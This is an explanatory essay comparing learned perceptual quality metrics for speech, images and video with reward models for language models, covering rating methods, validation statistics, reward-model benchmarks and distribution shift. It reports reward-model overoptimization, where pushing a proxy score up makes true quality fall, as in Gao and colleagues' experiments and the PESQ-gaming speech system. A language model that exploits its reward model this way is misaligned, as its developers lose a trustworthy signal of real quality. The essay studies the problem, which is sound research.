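# What learned perceptual quality metrics show about reward models as stand-ins for human judgment

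## From human opinions to an automatic score

A perceptual quality metric is a program that predicts how good people will say an image, a video or a sound is. Engineers want these programs because panels of viewers and listeners are slow and expensive. A reward model does a similar job for AI systems. Developers train it on human choices between outputs, then use its scores for new outputs in place of human judgment while they improve the system. Both kinds of score can differ greatly from human judgment. In *The PESQetarian* (2024), de Oliveira, Welker and colleagues built a speech-cleaning system that reached an excellent 3.82 on PESQ, the field's standard metric, but ten listeners rated its output worst of everything they heard, including the untreated noisy recordings.

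### Collecting the ratings

In category rating, the simplest way to ask people for their opinions, a listener hears a short clip and picks one of five labels, from bad (1) to excellent (5). The average over listeners is the clip's mean opinion score, or MOS. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency that sets telecommunications standards, describes the laboratory procedure for telephone speech in *Methods for subjective determination of transmission quality* (1996), usually called P.800. For television pictures, the ITU's *Methodologies for the subjective assessment of the quality of television images* (2023) sets a minimum of 15 observers and limits sessions to half an hour. Experimenters who use fewer observers must label the study "informal".

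The reliability of a MOS depends on how many people rated the item. The television standard requires a 95% confidence interval around every mean, calculated as plus or minus 1.96 × S/√N, where S is the standard deviation of the ratings and N is the number of raters. In *DNSMOS*, Reddy, Gopal and Cutler (2020) collected five or ten ratings per speech clip, and on many clips the standard deviation was over one point. With S = 1, the interval is plus or minus 0.62 points for ten raters and 0.88 for five, which is wide on a five-point scale. When new raters scored the same clips, the two sets of single-clip scores correlated at only about 0.5, while averages over many clips from one system correlated above 0.9. A MOS is therefore a poor measurement of a single clip, though a decent one of a system, and metrics like DNSMOS learn from single clips.

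Ratings also depend on the range of items in the session. A mediocre picture scores higher when the others are worse, so the ITU warns against reading ratings in absolute terms. In *An Open source Implementation of ITU-T Recommendation P.808 with Validation*, Naderi and Cutler (2020) moved category rating from the laboratory to Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and ran one test on five separate days with new raters each day. The raw scores shifted from run to run, but the ranking of the systems hardly changed, and most of the shift disappeared once they subtracted the score of the untreated recording. Crowd ratings also agreed closely with laboratory ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.92 between the two sets of MOS across 50 kinds of damage to a telephone channel. Getting this agreement required hearing tests, checks on background noise and questions with known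 answers to catch people who weren't listening.

Side-by-side tests deal with drift by including fixed points of comparison. The best known is MUSHRA, "multi stimulus test with hidden reference and anchor", from the ITU's *Method for the subjective assessment of intermediate quality level of audio systems* (2015). The listener can switch freely between the original recording, which is labeled, and several unlabeled versions, and grades each unlabeled version from 0 to 100. The unlabeled versions include the original again (the hidden reference) and two muffled copies, a low anchor with nothing above 3.5 kHz and a middle anchor with nothing above 7 kHz. The experimenter uses the hidden reference to identify unreliable listeners, dropping anyone who grades it below 90 on more than 15% of the items. The low anchor gives all listeners the same example of bad quality. The ITU adds that anchors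 influence the results and should resemble the faults of the systems under test. A muffled copy is therefore a sensible anchor for an audio compressor that removes treble, but probably a much worse one for a neural network that adds sounds that weren't in the original.

Forced choice does away with the scale. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, showed people a small image patch and two distorted copies, and asked which copy was closer to the original. A judgment took about three seconds, and they collected 484,000 of them. The price is that a single choice carries no information about how much better the winner is, and that people often disagree. If a fraction p of the judges picks one side, two judges drawn at random agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which for a four-to-one split is 68%. Over the whole test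 collection, Zhang and colleagues put human consistency at 73.9%. (A program that always sided with the majority would beat that figure, since it would match four judges out of five on the same split. "Better than human agreement" is therefore a lower bar than it sounds.)

### Turning ratings into a metric

Some automatic scores need no ratings. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), for decades a default for images and video, is calculated from the squared differences between the pixels of a processed picture and those of the original. Blurring a photograph changes each pixel only slightly, so PSNR can stay high even when anyone can see the blur. *VMAF* (2019), a talk by Zhi Li of Netflix, compares two pictures with almost identical PSNR, 29.1 and 29.3 decibels. Netflix's own perceptual metric gave them 20.4 and 69.8 out of 100.

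PSNR is a full-reference metric, meaning that it compares an item with its undamaged original. A no-reference metric uses only the item, so it can score a recording made in a noisy street, which has no clean original. Having the original limits what can go wrong, because the metric is given the right answer even if it measures the distance from it badly. Without an original, the standard of good quality has to be built entirely into the metric.

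The early perceptual metrics were full-reference, and engineers designed them by hand. PESQ aligns the clean and processed recordings in loudness and time, passes both through a model of human hearing, adds up the remaining differences over frequency and time, and maps the total onto the MOS scale. SSIM (structural similarity) plays roughly the same role for images. It is based on how people perceive structure in an image, and it belongs to a family of hand-designed image distances that *Evaluating Perceptual Distance Models by Fitting Binomial Distributions to Two-Alternative Forced Choice* (2024) traces to findings in vision science. Engineers based metrics like these mostly on theories of perception and used human ratings mainly to test those theories.

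Later metrics learn more of their formula from data. Netflix's VMAF computes several hand-built features of each video frame and combines them into one number with a support vector machine (a standard regression method) fitted to viewers' ratings. LPIPS, the metric that Zhang and colleagues fitted to their forced choices, uses the internal activations of a neural network trained to classify photographs instead of hand-built features. It runs the original patch and a distorted copy through the network and compares their activations layer by layer. To get a distance, it multiplies the difference in each channel by a learned weight, squares the result, averages over positions in the image and sums over layers. A second, very small network uses the distances of the two copies to predict which one the human picked. In the basic version the large network stays frozen, so for VGG, one of the three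 networks they tried, the human judgments determine just 1,472 weights.

DNSMOS, from Reddy and colleagues at Microsoft, learns from MOS directly and needs no original recording for comparison. They ran 600 noisy clips through more than 200 noise-suppression methods, which gave them about 120,000 rated clips, and trained a network to predict each clip's MOS from its spectrogram, a map of sound energy over time and frequency. A year later, *DNSMOS P.835* (Reddy, Gopal and Cutler, 2021) split the prediction into separate scores for the speech, the background noise and the overall impression. Most of the ratings in the original training data lay between 3 and 4, with few near either end of the scale, because the noise suppressors of 2020 weren't good enough to score higher. Tuning a system to push DNSMOS toward 5 therefore moves it into a range where the metric had few training examples.

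The ITU published the first edition of its television rating standard in 1974 and the current edition of P.800 in 1996. In 2001 it made PESQ a standard and issued the first version of MUSHRA. SSIM appeared in 2004. Netflix released VMAF as open source in June 2016, according to Streaming Learning Center's *Best Practices for Netflix’s VMAF Metric*. LPIPS followed in 2018 and DNSMOS in 2020. The ITU has since withdrawn PESQ in favor of its successor, POLQA, but speech researchers mostly kept using PESQ. Human panels are also still in use, and the ITU approved a new edition of *Subjective video quality assessment methods for multimedia applications* in July 2026.

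### How a reward model learns from choices

A reward model for text starts as a language model. Developers add an output that scores a prompt and response together with a single number. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, built theirs this way from OpenAI's GPT-3 models. Developers train reward models on forced choices, each consisting of a prompt, two responses, and a record of which response a human preferred.

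To learn from such a record, the model needs a rule that turns two scores into a probability. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of responses A and B. Then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If the two scores are equal, the probability is 0.5, and it approaches 1 as A's score rises further above the other. Training minimizes the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the human's choice.

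Suppose A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2. The difference is 1, so the model predicts that the human prefers A with probability 0.73. If the human does prefer A, the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If the human prefers B, the loss is −ln 0.27, or 1.31. Training then moves the scores further apart in the first case and closer together in the second, in proportion to the probability the model gave to the answer the human rejected (0.27 and 0.73, respectively). The reward model learns about human preferences only through these updates, repeated over many thousands of comparisons.

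The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would change nothing. Gao and colleagues therefore had to shift the scores from each of their reward models to a common zero point before comparing the models. Since both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, the data also don't determine how scores for one prompt relate to scores for another. A poem and an answer to a tax question may both score 2 without being equally good.

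The size of a gap is also easy to misread, because it measures how reliably people pick A rather than how much better A is. If four out of five raters prefer A, the loss is smallest when the scores differ by ln 4, about 1.4. If 99 out of 100 prefer A, it is smallest at a gap of about 4.6. A trivial flaw that everybody notices therefore gets a larger penalty than a serious one that half the raters miss. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses a version of the formula that divides the difference by a noise setting, so the same gap in quality can go with more or less agreement. But that setting is the same for all pairs, so it can't distinguish a subtle error from an unimportant one.

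A reward model learns from forced choices, as LPIPS does, and scores outputs without an original to compare them to, as DNSMOS does. The other steps are similar enough across all three to compare in a table.

| | Perceptual quality metric | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | Laboratory panels or paid online workers | Human labelers; in some experiments, a larger model that plays their part |
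| Items | Distorted images, videos or recordings, often with the original | Pairs of responses to the same prompt |
| Fitted model | Hand-built formula, regression on hand-built features, or neural network | Language model with a single-number output |
| Validation | Correlation with human ratings, or agreement with human choices | Loss or accuracy on comparisons kept out of training |
| Use | Comparing codecs, choosing encodes, training enhancement systems | Picking the best of several responses, training the language model |

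### Reporting, selecting and training

The last row of the table does not show an important difference between using a score to report results and using it to train a model.

Some people use a score only to report on a finished system, as video engineers do when they compare two codecs (programs that compress and decompress video) by VMAF. The score may be wrong, but it has not influenced the items it describes. In practice, reporting tends to turn into selection. De Oliveira and colleagues note that researchers sometimes rank speech systems by PESQ to decide which is the state of the art. A team that tries ten variants and publishes the one with the highest PESQ is already using the score to choose a system.

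Selecting means producing several candidates and keeping the one that scores highest. Netflix's Dynamic Optimizer, for example, searches through ways of encoding a video for the one with the best average VMAF at a given data rate. The equivalent for language models is best-of-n, which draws n responses to a prompt, scores them with the reward model, and keeps the highest-scoring one. Researchers call the AI system that produces the responses the policy, which is formally a probability distribution over the possible responses to each prompt. Best-of-n changes that distribution without changing the system's weights.

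Training goes further and changes the model's weights. For language models, this is usually done with reinforcement learning, in which the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. For images and sound, engineers prefer to follow the slope of the metric directly, and if the metric has no usable slope, they train a neural network to imitate it. Netflix and the University of Texas at Austin did this with VMAF to train an image compressor. *Multi-CMGAN+/+* (Close, Ravenscroft and colleagues, 2023) did it with DNSMOS. One of the paper's speech systems raised the predicted overall quality of real recordings from 2.84 to 3.42. On a separate simulated test, where clean originals existed, the same system worsened the match to the clean signal from 6.59 decibels to 3.36. The two measures disagree, and because the paper includes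 no listening test, we don't know which one listeners would agree with.

The usual measure of how far a policy has moved from where it started is the KL divergence. It is the average, over the new policy's responses, of the natural logarithm of how many times more likely each response is than it was under the old policy. The unit is the nat. For best-of-n the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so the best of 4 responses is 0.64 nats from the starting policy and the best of 1,000 is about 5.9. Gao and colleagues went up to the best of 60,000, which is still only about 10 nats. Reinforcement learning moves the policy much further in KL than best-of-n does for a similar improvement, so the divergence is useful for comparing runs of one method but misleading for comparing methods. Developers often cap the divergence, or subtract a penalty for it from the reward, to keep the policy near the kind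 of responses that the reward model has seen.

The reason for such caution is Goodhart's law, which comes from monetary policy: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." For scores that people optimize in place of human judgment, the law has a mild form and a severe one. In the mild form, the score is true quality plus random error, so picking the top scorers selects for lucky errors as well as quality. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, half of any gain in the score reflects better quality, and a higher score still means higher quality on average. Gao and colleagues found the severe form. As they pushed the score of their reward models up, the rating it was meant to predict, which came from a larger reward model instead of people, first improved and then got worse. Independent, normally distributed error can't cause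 that decline, so something else about the errors has to explain it.

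## What agreement with past ratings does and does not show

Before anyone optimizes a metric, its developers normally run it on items that people have already rated and publish how closely its scores agree with the ratings. A metric can do very well on this check and still be a poor guide for selection or training, largely because of which items the check used.

### The validation statistics

The simplest comparison, Spearman's rank correlation, uses only the order of the items, replacing every score and rating with its position in the ranking. For n items without ties, it equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between an item's two positions. If a metric orders five clips correctly except for swapping two neighbors, Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 0.9, whether the swapped clips were a tenth of a point or two points apart.

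Pearson's linear correlation depends on the size of the gaps between scores, but metric scores are rarely on the same scale as human ratings. A rise in VMAF from 90 to 95 needn't mean the same to viewers as a rise from 40 to 45. Analysts therefore fit an S-shaped curve that converts metric scores into predicted ratings, then correlate the predictions with the real ratings. The curve typically has four parameters, and analysts fit them to the same ratings they are testing against, which slightly inflates the correlation.

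Prediction error is the typical distance between the predicted and actual ratings, in rating points. The outlier ratio is the share of items whose predicted rating is off by more than twice the standard error of the mean rating. Correlation and prediction error can lead to very different judgments of the same metric, as an early test of video metrics showed.

### The first VQEG test

Broadcasters, telephone companies and research laboratories formed the Video Quality Experts Group (VQEG) in 1997 to help the ITU choose metrics to standardize. Ten organizations each submitted a metric in August 1998, without knowing most of the test material. Eight laboratories then collected 26,715 viewer ratings of 20 source sequences that VQEG had passed through 16 video systems. Different viewers rated the high-quality and low-quality material in each of the two television formats (50 and 60 Hz), so VQEG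 analyzed four groups of 90 clips separately.

*Final Report from the Video Quality Experts Group* (2000) gives results for nine of the ten metrics, because one developer ran its metric on only part of the material. Depending on the statistic, seven or eight of the nine were statistically equivalent to each other and to PSNR, a plain pixel comparison. VQEG concluded that none could replace human viewers and recommended none to the ITU.

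"Statistically equivalent" means that the statistical test detected no difference between the metrics, which is weaker than showing they were equally good. With 90 clips, a measured correlation of 0.80 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.71 to 0.86, even if we treat the clips as independent. VQEG also offered three reasons why PSNR did better than in earlier, smaller studies. The study covered a wider variety of damage than the perceptual metrics were tuned for. VQEG had carefully aligned each processed clip with its original, and PSNR performs badly when clips are misaligned. Everyone also watched from the same distance, so metrics that can adjust for viewing distance had no advantage.

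VQEG reported results for all the clips pooled together, for information only. In that pooled set, the metric with the highest fitted correlation reached 0.83, yet it missed the mean rating by more than two standard errors on 58% of the clips. A reader who saw only the correlation would probably have guessed far fewer misses.

According to VQEG's *Full Reference Television Phase II (FRTV-II)*, a second test ended in 2003, and the ITU judged four of the full-reference metrics tested accurate enough to include in its standards.

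### Agreement within one distortion

Image researchers have relied heavily on LIVE, a database of rated images from the University of Texas at Austin. Wang and Simoncelli (2005), in *Maximum Differentiation Competition*, reported how well two metrics correlated with LIVE's ratings, one distortion at a time. The metrics were SSIM, which Wang had helped design, and the negative logarithm of the squared error, which is PSNR apart from constants.

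| Distortion | Images | Squared error | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG 2000 compression, set 1 | 87 | 0.934 | 0.968 |
| JPEG 2000 compression, set 2 | 82 | 0.895 | 0.967 |
| JPEG compression, set 1 | 87 | 0.902 | 0.965 |
| JPEG compression, set 2 | 88 | 0.914 | 0.986 |
| Noise | 145 | 0.987 | 0.971 |
| Blur | 145 | 0.774 | 0.936 |
| Transmission errors | 145 | 0.881 | 0.944 |

SSIM is ahead everywhere except on noise, and its lead is largest on blur. But all these numbers are high, and it's worth asking what a metric has to do to get them. Within a row, the images differ mainly in their content and in how much of one distortion they contain. A program that simply measured the amount of blur would probably do well on the blur row. No row tests whether the metric can weigh blur against noise, so two metrics could both score 0.97 on every row and disagree about which of two differently damaged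 pictures looks better. A system trained on a metric can exchange one distortion for another, so it depends on exactly those comparisons. (Wang and Simoncelli presented the table as the conventional method, before proposing to search for images on which two metrics disagree.)

### Why the range of quality matters

A correlation depends on the spread of the items as well as on the metric. Suppose a metric's score equals human quality plus an independent error. If quality has a standard deviation of σ_q and the error has one of σ_e, then

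correlation = σ_q / √(σ_q² + σ_e²)

If quality has a standard deviation of 1.0 across the whole database and the metric's error has a standard deviation of 0.3, the metric's correlation with quality is 1/√1.09, or 0.96, and most people would call the metric excellent. If quality has a standard deviation of only 0.1 among the best items and the error is still 0.3, the correlation among those items is 0.1/√0.10, or 0.32.

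The same drop appears in how often the metric picks the better of two random items. With normally distributed quality and error, it is right 91% of the time over the full range and 60% of the time among the top items. This happens because the differences among the top items are smaller than the metric's errors, which are as large as they were over the full range.

Selection and training both take place among those top items. A metric that can only tell good codecs from badly broken ones doesn't help an engineer compare two modern codecs. Best-of-n compares responses that one policy wrote to the same prompt, and training keeps moving the policy toward responses that already score well. The calculation is also fairly generous, because it assumes that errors at the top are no larger than elsewhere and are unrelated to what the optimizer changes.

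The VQEG data contain something like this effect. On the low-quality 60 Hz clips, six of the nine metrics had a higher fitted correlation than PSNR, and the best reached 0.891. On the high-quality 60 Hz clips, none of them beat PSNR, and the metric that had reached 0.891 fell to 0.746. Range can't be the whole explanation, because PSNR's correlation was higher on the high-quality clips, at 0.801 compared with 0.733. The two groups also contained different kinds of damage.

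A narrow range also makes metrics hard to compare. VQEG later wrote that its first test, *Full Reference Television Phase I (FRTV-I)*, produced data with too little power to discriminate between metrics because the chosen video systems covered a narrow range of quality. A validation test therefore needs a wide range to separate the metrics, but the resulting agreement score then overstates how well the best metric will do among good items. Reporting the prediction error separately for the best items would help.

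### Few sources and reused tests

Rated databases provide less evidence than their size implies because they contain many versions of the same scenes. LIVE's 779 distorted images come from 29 photographs, and each group in the first VQEG test used ten scenes. A metric that misjudges fine texture will tend to misjudge every version of a finely textured scene, so 90 clips from ten scenes provide much less evidence than 90 clips from 90 scenes.

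One of the VQEG entries had this problem. Its developers, at a US government telecommunications laboratory, found that it accounted for nearly all the differences between video systems when they averaged over scenes. It did worse on individual clips because it predicted more damage in a few highly detailed scenes than viewers could see. With so few scenes in a test, adding or dropping two detailed ones could change a metric's standing considerably.

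Collecting more ratings helps only up to a point. Ma, Duanmu and colleagues point out in *Group Maximum Differentiation Competition* that a large rating experiment covers a few thousand images at most, while the space of possible images has as many dimensions as an image has pixels, often millions. It is doubtful that the sample represents that space, and checking would require ratings that nobody has.

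Reusing the same test images weakens the evidence further. A team tries many variants of a metric on LIVE and publishes the best one, and the next team starts from that paper. The published metrics can become fitted to the test images this way even if nobody trains on them. In *Comparison of Full-Reference Image Quality Models for Optimization of Image Processing Systems*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2021) warn that heavy reuse of LIVE and a similar database, TID2013, may produce metrics that generalize poorly to distortions those databases lack. They instead compared metrics by using them as training losses. VQEG released its clips after its first test and told researchers not to compare metrics trained on them with the original entries, whose developers had never seen most of the material.

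### What reward model benchmarks measure

Reward model developers mostly report accuracy, the share of test comparisons in which the reward model gives the better response the higher score. Like a rank correlation, accuracy ignores how far apart the scores are.

RewardBench, the first widely used benchmark, appeared in 2024. It contains 2,985 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response, so random guessing scores 50%. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes RewardBench's four areas as chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. Many of the pairs compare working code with buggy code, or a proper refusal with an improper one.

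*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy, mathematics and precise instructions such as avoiding the letter "u". For most prompts, the reward model must score one correct response above three wrong ones, so guessing gives 25%. Models score about 20 points lower than on the first version. Part of that drop must come from the format, because a model that beats any single wrong response 90% of the time would beat all three only 73% of the time if the comparisons were independent. The labels come from program checks, language model judges, rubrics and manual review, so the benchmark mostly measures whether a reward model recognizes correct or suitable answers, which isn't quite the same as predicting what people prefer.

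The range problem applies here too. A reward model in use has to rank similar responses from one policy, whereas benchmark pairs often contain a planted error or come from two different systems. Frick and colleagues built a test closer to actual use, with 32 responses per prompt from the same language model and automatic checks of which were correct. They selected nine reward models that did well on RewardBench. On pairs of one correct and one incorrect response, each model averaged between 56% and 69% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%.

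Some developers may also have tuned their reward models to the first version of RewardBench. Malik and colleagues suspect this because scores on the two versions agreed more closely for reward models they trained themselves than for other developers' models. For the new version, they took about 70% of the prompts from unpublished user conversations and checked for overlap with 20 common tests of language models.

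### From benchmark accuracy to trained policies

To test directly whether a reward model's validation score predicts results, researchers can train one policy with each of several reward models. Frick and colleagues did this with their nine, starting every policy from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each of 8,000 prompts, they used a reward model to score 16 responses, then labeled the highest-scoring response as chosen and another as rejected. They trained the policy on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which does not sample new responses during training. Users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous answers, cast 12,190 votes on the results.

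The nine policies scored between 1172 and 1216 on the site's scale, and the untrained starting model scored 1178, each with an uncertainty of about 10 points. Four of the nine therefore showed no measurable improvement. RewardBench rankings correlated negatively with the human results. Since all nine reward models performed strongly on RewardBench, we would expect a weak correlation, as in the range example. A negative correlation may have a further cause, perhaps tuning to the benchmark, but nine models are too few to be sure.

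Accuracy on a fresh set of 16,038 human votes did better, with a correlation of 0.77. That correlation rests on only nine models, so its 95% interval is wide, from about 0.2 to 0.95. It may also be inflated, because Frick and colleagues compared many candidate measures against the same nine outcomes, and one could fit well by chance. How well a reward model ranked 20 chatbots overall had almost no relation to how well the resulting policy performed, although its accuracy on single pairs was related. An overall ranking averages over many responses, which hides errors on individual ones, and training acts on individual responses.

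Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, ran a similar comparison in a synthetic setting. They found a weak positive correlation between reward models' accuracy and policy quality, and models of similar accuracy produced quite different policies.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives one explanation. Reinforcement learning makes a response more likely according to how far its reward lies above the policy's average. If a reward model gives nearly the same score to everything the policy is likely to write, these increases are tiny, even when the scores rank the responses correctly. Razin and colleagues proved a lower limit on the time a given improvement takes, which depends on the reward variance, the spread of scores over the policy's own responses. The limit scales as the variance to the power −1/3, so making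 the variance 1,000 times smaller raises the limit tenfold.

They tested this on a small language model, Pythia-2.8B, using a stronger "gold" reward model in place of the human judge. They trained five reward models on data with different shares of comparisons between the policy's own responses. The one trained with none of these was right on 76% of pairs from other systems but only 59% of pairs from the policy. The one trained only on the policy's responses was right on 63% of pairs from other systems and 66% from the policy. They also built a reward model that ranked all responses correctly but with very small gaps between their scores, and the policy improved more slowly with it than with less accurate reward models. After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on other systems' responses. The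 correlation was highest, at 0.94, with an average of reward variance and overall accuracy.

The artificial flat model lowers the figure for accuracy, and Razin and colleagues note that the relationship changes with the set of reward models. Their result also concerns the speed of improvement early in training. With longer training, gains from a less accurate reward model level off sooner and can reverse. Best-of-n uses only the order in which a reward model ranks responses, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it.

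Some ranking errors also matter more than others. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a simplified policy and finds that a wrong score does little damage if the score stays below the policy's average score, or if the policy almost never writes that response. Scoring a mediocre response too low can even speed up learning when the policy already writes it often, because that response can otherwise keep gaining probability and delay progress toward a better one. Ordinary accuracy counts every mistake equally. When Shang and colleagues weighted mistakes by their likely harm, accuracy usually became a better predictor of the trained policy's performance, though the correlation was sometimes still weak.

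Researchers compare newer benchmarks on this kind of prediction. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that its scores correlate significantly better than those of other benchmarks with results from both best-of-n and reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues point out that such correlations depend on which tasks researchers use to judge the policy, which makes these comparisons hard to interpret.

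### Accuracy as a screen

Defenders of these benchmarks can reply that a test can be useful without ranking the best reward models correctly, as long as it screens out the bad ones. The evidence mostly supports them. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models, with a wide range of benchmark scores, to pick the best of 16 responses on seven sets of tasks. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the results. The wide range of scores raises that correlation, but developers screening reward models also face a wide range.

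They also trained policies with 17 reward models using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Low benchmark scores roughly predicted poor results, but reward models scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 all produced about equally good policies. A smaller comparison of four public reward models by Razin and colleagues also showed the value of screening. The model with the lowest RewardBench score, 65.4, had the highest reward variance, and the reward it assigned rose fastest during training, but it was too inaccurate for the gold reward to benefit. Even the first VQEG test worked as a screen, since its correlations showed that one metric, an unfinished entry from a European research project, was clearly worse than the rest.

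A high score doesn't guarantee that a reward model will suit a particular policy. In the PPO experiments, several top scorers on RewardBench 2 barely improved the policy because they were built from a different model. The policy came from Tulu, a family that the Allen Institute for AI had built on Llama, while those reward models came from Meta's own instruction-tuned version of Llama. Malik and colleagues call benchmark accuracy necessary but not sufficient for good reinforcement learning. They advise developers to reproduce a high-scoring reward model's recipe in their own training setup instead of downloading the model itself.

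## Metrics meeting distortions they were not trained on

A metric can become inaccurate even when no one optimizes for it. When engineers adopt a new way to compress or clean up signals, the new method distorts them in new ways, and the metric's published accuracy no longer applies. Researchers call this distribution shift, a difference between the items a metric was fitted on and the items people now apply it to.

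### Missing features and misleading ones

Fitting can find the right weight for a feature only if that feature varied in the training data. Suppose viewers give a flawless picture a 5 and take off one point for each unit of blur and two for each unit of false texture, but no training picture contains false texture. Regression then learns the penalty for blur but not the one for false texture, so the metric gives a sharp picture with one unit of false texture a 5, while viewers give it a 3.

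A metric can also make the opposite error, penalizing a harmless feature because it always came with real damage in training. Older speech codecs kept the coded speech aligned in time with the original, so a difference between the two was usually noise or corruption that listeners disliked. A metric that penalizes all differences does well on such codecs. If a new codec shifts a voice's timing by an amount nobody can hear, the metric still penalizes it.

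Hand-designed metrics have the same problem. Their designers pick features and settings that work on the distortions available at the time.

### PESQ outside the telephone network

The ITU's *Perceptual evaluation of speech quality (PESQ)* (2001) is a standard for narrow-band telephone networks and speech codecs, which carry roughly 300 to 3,400 Hz. PESQ does well in that setting. In *WARP-Q*, Jassim, Skoglund and colleagues (2021) report a correlation of 0.91 between PESQ scores and listeners' ratings, both on an ITU collection of older codecs and on common faults of internet calls.

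They also tried eight low-bit-rate codecs, four of them generative. A generative codec transmits a compact description of the speech, from which a neural network synthesizes a new waveform. On this set, PESQ's correlation was 0.49. Eight codecs are too few for a precise estimate (the 95% interval runs from about −0.3 to 0.9), but *Speech Quality Factors for Traditional and Neural-Based Low Bit Rate Vocoders* (2020) reports the same split on similar codecs, with PESQ scores tracking listeners' ratings for the older codecs but not for the generative ones. Jassim and colleagues suspect that tiny shifts in timing and pitch are the cause. PESQ corrects for an overall delay but not for these shifts, so it counts them as damage.

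Their own metric, WARP-Q, allows for the shifts by matching each 400-millisecond piece of the coded speech to the best-fitting section of the original, letting the timing stretch or shrink. Its correlation had a magnitude of 0.89 on the eight codecs and 0.88 on the older ITU codecs, where PESQ did better. Some of the timing differences that WARP-Q allows for were probably useful evidence of damage from the older codecs.

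WARP-Q also underrated the next kind of codec. *A Streamwise GAN Vocoder for Wideband Speech Coding* (2021) presents a codec based on a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network produces speech and a second is trained to tell it from real recordings. POLQA, the successor to PESQ, gave this codec 2.72 at 1.6 kbit/s and a conventional codec 3.68 at 5.9 kbit/s. POLQA, WARP-Q and an intelligibility metric all ranked the new codec first among three neural codecs, as did listeners. But the metrics scored generative codecs as a group lower than listeners did. An engineer could have used the metrics to choose between neural codecs, though not to decide whether to switch to one from a conventional codec.

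Noise suppressors were a milder problem for PESQ. In a public contest of noise suppressors, Reddy and colleagues found a rank correlation with listeners' ratings of 0.82 for PESQ and 0.84 for POLQA, compared with 0.94 for DNSMOS. Both older metrics penalized certain artifacts more than listeners did. DNSMOS had an advantage in this comparison because it was trained on the output of noise suppressors.

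The ITU withdrew PESQ on January 5, 2024. The current edition of POLQA, ITU's *Perceptual objective listening quality prediction* (2018), covers bands up to the full 20 to 20,000 Hz. Its scope section lists technologies on which POLQA has not been validated and states that it cannot replace listening tests. The wider band does not solve the problem with generative codecs. POLQA's correlation was 0.71 on the eight codecs that Jassim and colleagues tested, compared with 0.96 on the older ITU codecs.

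PESQ has since done surprisingly well on some neural codecs. Lanzendörfer and Grötschla (2025), in *Evaluating Objective Speech Quality Metrics for Neural Audio Codecs*, ran MUSHRA listening tests on six recent neural systems. PESQ's correlation with listeners' ratings was 0.89 on clean speech and 0.90 on speech with background sound. Of the other metrics, only SCOREQ did comparably well on both. The panels were small, with 11 and 17 listeners.

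This result can be reconciled with the earlier one. On clean speech, five of the six systems followed the original waveform fairly closely, with less than a third as much energy in the error as in the speech. The sixth, Multi-Band Diffusion, followed it least closely and also sounded much worse than expected. Distance from the original therefore went together with audible damage, as in 2001. A single bad system also widens the range of quality, which raises correlations.

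DNSMOS reached only 0.68 on the clean speech and −0.07 on the speech with background sound. It was trained on the output of noise suppressors, where background sound is a fault, and it doesn't compare clips with an original, so it has no way to detect that the background belongs in these clips.

### Restored images and invented detail

Image restoration changed in a similar way when researchers began using GANs for super-resolution, the task of enlarging small pictures. A GAN fills in fur, leaves or brickwork that looks real but differs from the original in its details. The older databases of rated images contained no distortions of this kind.

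Gu, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *PIPAL*, built a database of 29,000 distorted images by making 116 versions of each of 250 image patches. These include the output of 19 GAN-based methods. They used more than 1.13 million human choices to calculate Elo ratings, the system used in chess. Elo is the Bradley-Terry model on a different scale, where a 200-point lead means that people prefer the higher-rated image 76% of the time.

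The best metric Gu and colleagues tested was PieAPP, a neural network that other researchers had trained on human preferences. Its rank correlation was about 0.71 on PIPAL, down from about 0.90 on the older TID2013 database. Some of that drop is unrelated to GANs, because they deliberately left severe distortions out of PIPAL, which narrowed the range of quality. The super-resolution results are more informative when split by method.

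| Metric | Older methods | Networks trained for high PSNR | GANs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| SSIM | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.34 |
| IFC (hand-designed) | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| LPIPS (AlexNet version) | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| PieAPP | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| PI (no-reference) | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.02 |

All the metrics do worst on GANs. The range of quality may also differ between the columns, but that can't explain why PSNR put whole methods in the wrong order. Of the 12 methods that Gu and colleagues compared, RCAN had the highest PSNR (25.2 decibels) and ESRGAN, a GAN, had the second lowest (22.5). Viewers rated ESRGAN best, 79 Elo points above RCAN, which corresponds to preferring it over RCAN about 61% of the time.

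Spatial misalignment seems to be part of the cause here as well. FSIMc, another hand-designed metric, was about as bad at judging slightly warped pictures (a correlation of 0.31) as at judging GAN output (0.41). People hardly notice when texture or an edge moves by a pixel. Gu and colleagues changed the network inside LPIPS to make it less sensitive to such movement, but its correlation on GAN images rose only from 0.49 to 0.51, so most of the problem must have other causes.

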